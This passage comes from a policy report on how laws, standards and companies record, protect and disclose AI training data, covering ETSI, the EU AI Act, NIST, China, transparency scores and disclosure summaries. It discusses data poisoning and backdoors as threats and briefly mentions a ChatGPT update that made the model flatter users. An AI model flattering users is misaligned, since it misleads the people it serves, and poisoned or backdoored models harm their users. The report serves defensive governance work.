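The standard barely covers paid raters. Its recommendation to document feedback would cover the fact that labels came from a contractor, but the standard does not require or recommend recording the raters' qualifications, the instructions they followed or the AI suggestions they saw. It also does not mention model-generated data, although ETSI had recognised in 2021 that models can be part of the supply chain and generate data for further training.

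The role of data custodian also suits some inputs better than others. ETSI accepts that one system may have several custodians, including some for data from public databases. A database's owner may agree to be its custodian, but the owner of a shipping forum has never agreed to protect anyone's training data and may not know that the retailer copied its pages. In practice, the retailer has to act as custodian of every page from the moment it stores a copy.

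### Guidance from the security agencies

The May 2025 guidance fills some of these gaps. The US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in defence, government and critical infrastructure. It is voluntary, but it is much more specific about signatures than EN 304 223.

The agencies recommend that developers digitally sign the original data, and that whoever changes it later signs the new version. They explicitly include data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and want signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Anyone who changes an item should document the change and save the result as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The developer should check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database.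 If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

Under these rules, the contractor who changed the retailer's refund period would have had to either sign the change or leave it unsigned, which would have stopped the next training run. Signatures would not catch an entry that was wrong from the start.

User feedback gets the same treatment as other training data. CISA and its partners call for retesting a model each time new feedback enters it. They also recommend cleaning the data before any process that adjusts the model's parameters, including small updates that EN 304 223 might not cover.

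For data from the web, the agencies' advice depends on who collected it. Maintainers of image lists should attach a hash to each original file, fetch the files again periodically, and remove or review any that have changed. Sites such as Wikipedia should take their snapshots in random order, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. Developers who crawl the web themselves have no trusted original to compare with, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites.

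Agreement between sites is useful only if the sites are independent. The retailer found the parcel carrier's text on three sites, but if two had copied it after someone tampered with the original, all three would agree on the false version. The method also requires the developer to count the copies before deduplication removes them.

Buyers should consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that had never looked for poisoning could sign it honestly. The retailer should therefore also ask what the supplier checked and what it found. The agencies suggest that suppliers provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

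The advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them is also outdated. Souly and colleagues later found that even a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly weakened their attack, so this is a poor defence against a backdoor.

The other is a rule of thumb for telling attacks from drift, the mismatch that gradually develops between a model's training data and the world. The agencies say that slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users changed its behavior abruptly without any attacker, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses its trigger.

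The agencies also advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If the retailer's assistant used confidential customer messages to write the 50,000 answers that later trained the email model, those answers would need the same protection as the messages. This seems a sensible default because the answers may repeat customers' details, though it seems cautious for a generic sentence about delivery times.

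The Australian Cyber Security Centre has since published separate guidance on AI supply chains (2025, updated March 2026), in which it warns that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can already be compromised when an organisation obtains them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its main rules on training data don't apply yet because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm COBALT, systems for uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and border control must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. The first group originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

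Four articles of the AI Act set the main technical duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording and marks each change.

| Article | What it requires | Limit for tracing training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Suitable practices for data collection, origin, labelling, cleaning and possible bias | Developers can meet it with records of whole datasets |
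| 11, documentation | Technical documents, kept up to date, that show compliance | Smaller companies may use a simplified form |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | The logs concern how the system runs, not how it learned |
| 15, accuracy and security | Measures against data poisoning and confidentiality attacks "where appropriate" | No particular check or success rate |

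Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It sets no pass mark, whereas China's standard for generative AI services lets up to 4% of a sample fail. Having no pass mark avoids false comfort about the data, but leaves developers and regulators to argue about how much effort was possible.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must cover. Where relevant, this includes the provenance of training datasets and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. The maker of a recruitment tool would therefore have to describe its labelling procedure, but not identify which rater labelled which application or list the records used in each training run.

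In Article 12, "traceability" refers to the "functioning of the system". The logs it requires might show that a recruitment tool rejected a candidate on a certain day, but they wouldn't show which training examples had shaped that decision. ETSI cautions that even recording every decision in detail could overload a system that makes decisions very quickly.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, but it lets them delete automatic logs after six months unless another law or the system's purpose calls for longer. Six months would have been long enough for the retailer to trace the forum posts, but too short to trace the illegal links in LAION-5B. A developer that stores the details of user ratings only in its operating logs could therefore legally delete them before anyone discovers an attack.

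Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the systems' later inputs. OpenAI's goblins illustrate this kind of feedback loop, although ChatGPT isn't automatically a high-risk system and it's unclear whether a tendency to mention goblins counts as bias. Developers would struggle to look for these loops without recording which training data came from their own models, so the requirement gives them an indirect reason to keep lineage records.

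The Act's strictest confidentiality rules for training data apply when developers use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a allows this only when strictly necessary. Developers must use safeguards such as pseudonyms, control and document who has access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended. No other party may access the data, which appears to rule out sending it to an outside labelling company.

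Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies services or components for it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs to comply. A labelling company probably counts as such a supplier. The July amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines, so a recruitment company could use the duty to insist on raters' records.

Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties for years. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a company launched a recruitment tool in November 2027 and retrained it every month, the tool's data and behaviour could change completely while its design, narrowly interpreted, stayed the same. Regulators might reject that interpretation,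 but a standard that aims to cover retraining would do better to make the duty depend on whether the parameters have changed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. The simplified form should still record which data went into each update, because a small company's model is no harder to poison than a large company's.

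### The missing European standards

European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific tasks. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. To count as harmonised, a standard must be written at the formal request of the European Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, whose joint committee JTC 21 is writing the standards. The drafts most relevant to training data are prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. COBALT cites unfinished standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules. Until the standards are ready, developers have to decide for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

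EN 304 223 can't simply take their place. ETSI said in May 2025 that it had not started any work specifically to answer the Commission's request. Its experts can attend JTC 21's meetings, though, and the committee may cite ETSI's documents. Following EN 304 223 may help a company explain its choices to a regulator, but it doesn't by itself create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

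### ISO, NIST and China

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, fills part of the gap that ETSI found in 2021. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. One control calls for a documented process for recording the provenance of data throughout the life of the data and the AI system. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the decision. The certificate covers the management system, so it is weak evidence that any particular record is complete.

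The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, including how to measure it, requirements for managing it and how to prepare data, including labels. The series is therefore more useful for checking content than for detecting tampering. A dataset could score well on completeness and balance and still contain 250 poisoned records.

The US standards institute NIST gives more direct security advice. SP 800-218A, its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely, advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training, fine-tuning or alignment. It also recommends tracking the data's provenance when it is known and documenting which data has no known provenance. That last step takes little effort, and it discourages guessing. If the retailer bought a dataset whose seller wouldn't name its sources, the record would show that the provenance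 was unknown.

NIST has since begun to adapt its general security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed sets of controls for several situations, including developing a model and fine-tuning one. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. These documents are voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule requires them.

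China's two 2025 standards, on generative AI services and on data labelling, have a similar formal status but probably more practical force. The GB/T in their numbers means they are recommended, but China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services are binding. Those rules require providers to use lawful data sources, write clear labelling rules, train labellers and spot-check their work. Some providers must also pass a security assessment. A provider that ignored the standards would have to convince officials that it had met the binding rules in some other way.

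### Which duties cover which inputs

The next table shows how laws, standards and official guidance cover each input for a developer in the EU in December 2026. "Binding" means a law already applies. "Recommended" means a standard or official guidance, from any country, specifically covers the input. "Absent" means only general rules about training data cover it. The table leaves out the public summaries of training data that makers of general-purpose models must publish.

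| Input | Lineage | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Recommended: web address and time of collection (EN 304 223) | Recommended: hashes and signatures (security agencies) | Binding for personal data (GDPR); recommended for other sensitive data |
| Raters' labels | Recommended: detailed records of labels and corrections (China) | Recommended: signed data for learning from human feedback (security agencies) | Binding for raters' personal data (GDPR); recommended for other sensitive data |
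| User feedback | Recommended: feedback listed as a source, without accounts or model versions (EN 304 223) | Recommended: the same protection as other training data (security agencies) | Binding for personal data (GDPR); recommended for the rest |
| Model-generated data | Absent: no specific duty to record the generating model or its prompt | Absent: general rules only | Binding for any personal data it contains (GDPR); recommended for the rest |

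Every "binding" entry in the table comes from the GDPR. As ETSI pointed out, the regulation requires security without prescribing how to achieve it, and it doesn't protect a company's refund policy or grading criteria, because they aren't personal data.

From December 2027, the AI Act will make some of the requirements in the lineage and integrity columns binding for the first group of high-risk systems, and its wording is broad enough to cover all four inputs. The maker of a recruitment tool that learns from users' ratings will then have to document where those ratings came from, but not which accounts gave them or which version of the tool they applied to.

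## What developers record and disclose in practice

A developer that publishes almost nothing about its training data may still keep good records of it. Outsiders can easily miss this because most evidence of developers' practices comes from public documents. The table separates what developers record for themselves, what they give customers and what they publish.

| Evidence | Internal records | Given to customers | Published |
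|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency scores | Hints only | No | Yes |
| Summaries that California and the EU require | Hints only | No | Yes |
| Audits of websites that host datasets and models | No | What anyone who downloads a file receives | Yes |
| Studies of open-source code | Yes, for open projects | No | Yes |
| Companies' accounts of their own mistakes | Glimpses | No | Yes |

### Records inside companies

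OpenAI needed detailed records to trace its models' mentions of goblins to a faulty reward. But companies rarely announce investigations that failed for lack of records, so published accounts probably make record-keeping look better than it is.

The review by Nirujan and colleagues covers two studies of developers' practices. One examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Their developers mostly logged training metrics, settings and system performance, and rarely kept the fairness or privacy results. Projects without such libraries probably keep even less. The other study covered 53,925 open-source repositories and found that simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools that manage the whole training process or check a model after release. Developers seem to adopt tools that help them immediately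 and resist those that require rebuilding their process.

Experiment tracking is the part of lineage with the best evidence of everyday use. A tracker typically stores the settings and results of each training run, but not where a data record came from unless someone adds that information.

More complete systems exist mainly as research designs. HyCoSS puts hashes of the data, scripts, settings and model into a hash tree and records the root on a shared ledger. AI Passport uses the PROV vocabulary to describe the history of medical data and models, and LIFEDATA keeps versions of labels with information about the people who made them. Nirujan and colleagues don't rate how ready each design is or give an example of a company that has relied on one for years.

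The reviewers' map of the research also shows 30 studies on monitoring a model in use but only one on data labelling. The exact counts depend on which studies the reviewers included, and they often disagreed about that at first (their kappa was 0.28 when they read the full texts), but those choices are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### What customers receive

Outsiders seldom see contracts and private technical documents, which would be the best evidence of what developers record and disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks. The four companies in their study that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on openness about data, computing and other inputs. IBM advertises its models by pointing out that some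 competitors trained on pirated data.

This doesn't show that a customer gets a lineage record. If the retailer fine-tunes a commercial model, it may receive assurances about copyright and security but be unable to find out whether the model was trained on the shipping forum's false customs rules.

### Transparency scores

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could respond before the scores became final.

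Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data. Some cover the largest sources of user data, human-made data and synthetic data, and others cover the instructions and working conditions of the people who produced the data. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it.

| Company | How it acquired data | What the data is like |
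|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI scored 8%, or one point out of 12, although its goblin investigation required detailed records. The Index measures what companies publish, so a low score is poor evidence of bad record-keeping. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked for it, so they evidently had information they hadn't published. A high score can also be misleading, because a company can earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

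Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall came from changes to the index, since 55 of its 100 indicators were new and others had become stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from training data when the user asks them to delete it.

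### Licences, documentation and signatures on public sites

Developers who download public datasets depend on the information provided on the hosting site. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time and error rates were above 50%. These figures date from 2023, but models derived from those trained on the datasets may still be in use.

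Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The study didn't check each description against the data, so even complete descriptions may contain errors.

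Signing has spread more slowly. Gan and Ghodsi attribute the risk of tampered datasets and models to existing machine-learning systems, which don't check authenticity. Sigstore already ties a signature to a developer's online identity and records it in a public log, so a lack of tools isn't the main obstacle. Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) compared four software registries, including Hugging Face, and found that requiring signatures increased their number, while better tools improved their quality. Signatures were rare on Hugging Face, which didn't require them. The study covered models rather than datasets, and it is too old to show how common signing is in late 2026.

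### California's statements

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they offer a generative AI system to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published something by the deadline, and that the law itself sets no penalty for failing to publish.

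OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users, "human trainers and researchers", and synthetic data. It doesn't name any dataset or mention ratings or preference data. A reader can't tell which model used which source, so most retraining wouldn't change the statement.

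Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), describes Anthropic's statement as more structured and expects other developers to copy these early examples. Smaller companies' statements can be just as general. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) discloses that the company commissioned some of its datasets and made others from "synthetic distilled data", which normally means the output of another model.

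### The EU's summaries

Since August 2025, the EU has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must use a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The form has separate sections for user data and synthetic data, but none for paid raters.

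At first, most large companies didn't publish the required summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could find only five summaries to assess in March 2026, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks throughout. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

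Penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are marked as first versions. The timing suggests that OpenAI published the summaries because of the threat of a fine, after a year in which the legal duty alone had not led it to do so.

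The next table compares OpenAI's California statement with two recent EU summaries, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, EU | Anthropic, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Information from users; no mention of ratings | Interactions with ChatGPT and Codex; no mention of ratings | Chats and coding sessions, including those that users report with thumbs or feedback buttons |
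| Paid raters | "Human trainers" | Vendors and professionals who create data; no mention of raters' preferences | Preference data, but not who supplied it |
| Model-generated data | Yes, no model named | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed models | Types of model, none named |

OpenAI's list of generating models is the most useful entry for tracing. Outsiders can see from it that GPT-6 Astra trained on text from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the models with the goblin habit. The list doesn't show how much of that text OpenAI used or whether it removed the goblin references first.

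Another entry could soon go out of date. OpenAI answered no when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, as expected in a summary dated the day before the model's release. But OpenAI also states that the summary's disclosures apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so it will have to change the answer if it retrains the model on its own users' chats.

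Some entries are hard to interpret. OpenAI lists its web crawling period as March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015 and told California that it started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may come from an archive that someone else collected.

AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's summary, scored it 100% for consistency, 56% for transparency, 49% for usefulness and 40% for completeness. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, criticised Anthropic for not listing the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data. It also found little detail on how the company keeps up with users' requests about their data. Such an assessment can identify blanks and vague answers, but checking whether the answers are accurate requires access to the training data.

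Anthropic has disclosed more about raters elsewhere, including in a system card quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and in a notice on model training. Readers have to combine these documents to get the full picture, and the documents don't all describe the same model.

### The dispute over disclosure

Developers' main argument against detailed disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. PYMNTS, drawing on Goodwin's analysis, reports that companies see how they select, mix and treat training data as core intellectual capital, and that competitors could copy it from a detailed disclosure. Preparing the data can also be expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing.

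Yet IBM also earned every point for disclosure about data. IBM's business customers ask for openness, so it may gain more from disclosure than a company with millions of ordinary users would. Still, its example makes it hard to argue that disclosure is commercially impossible. The trade-secret argument is much stronger for some facts than for others. The exact mixture of sources might help a competitor, but a competitor would probably learn little from knowing that a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings.

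xAI has taken the argument to court. It sued California over AB 2013 shortly before the law took effect, while, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic published their statements and didn't sue. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, expected an appeal ruling in late 2026.

Copyright gives companies another reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, and Wan and colleagues think that such lawsuits discourage disclosure. In December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The lawyer pointed to the company's growing cooperation with publishers. Blankvoort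 and colleagues reply that without disclosure, copyright holders can't check whether developers respect their wishes. Companies' fear of lawsuits is a weak reason for lawmakers to accept nondisclosure, unless most of the lawsuits would be groundless.

Privacy and security are better reasons to withhold individual records. Published lineage records could expose users and raters, and a precise list of websites would show attackers where to post poisoned data. The interest in Mercor's stolen files suggests that rivals and criminals would read such material closely. Developers could still publish totals or general methods. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their models from theft. These include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

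Disclosure also takes staff time. One company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy to write a report. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies can complete the EU's form because small open-source teams have done so. That is a fair point about the form, but a team that trained mostly on public datasets has an easier job than a company that must account for years of private purchases and user chats.

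Confidential access for auditors would meet many of these objections. Suppose an auditor wants to check the retailer's lineage records for March. The retailer has already put the root of that month's hash tree in a public log, so it can't substitute a cleaner dataset for the visit. The auditor picks 300 records at random, examines them on the retailer's computers and publishes only the result. If all 300 have complete lineage, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the million records lack it. The auditor could also search for the hash of a publisher's article and tell the publisher only whether it was there, although this would miss edited copies.

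Such an audit wouldn't find a small poisoning attack or prove that the retailer trained on the logged dataset. The auditor also needs to be independent, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays them. Wan and colleagues note similar doubts about the outside experts whom developers hire to test models for risks. There are few examples to learn from so far. Of the 13 companies, IBM and at most one other earned the point for giving a third party direct access to training data.
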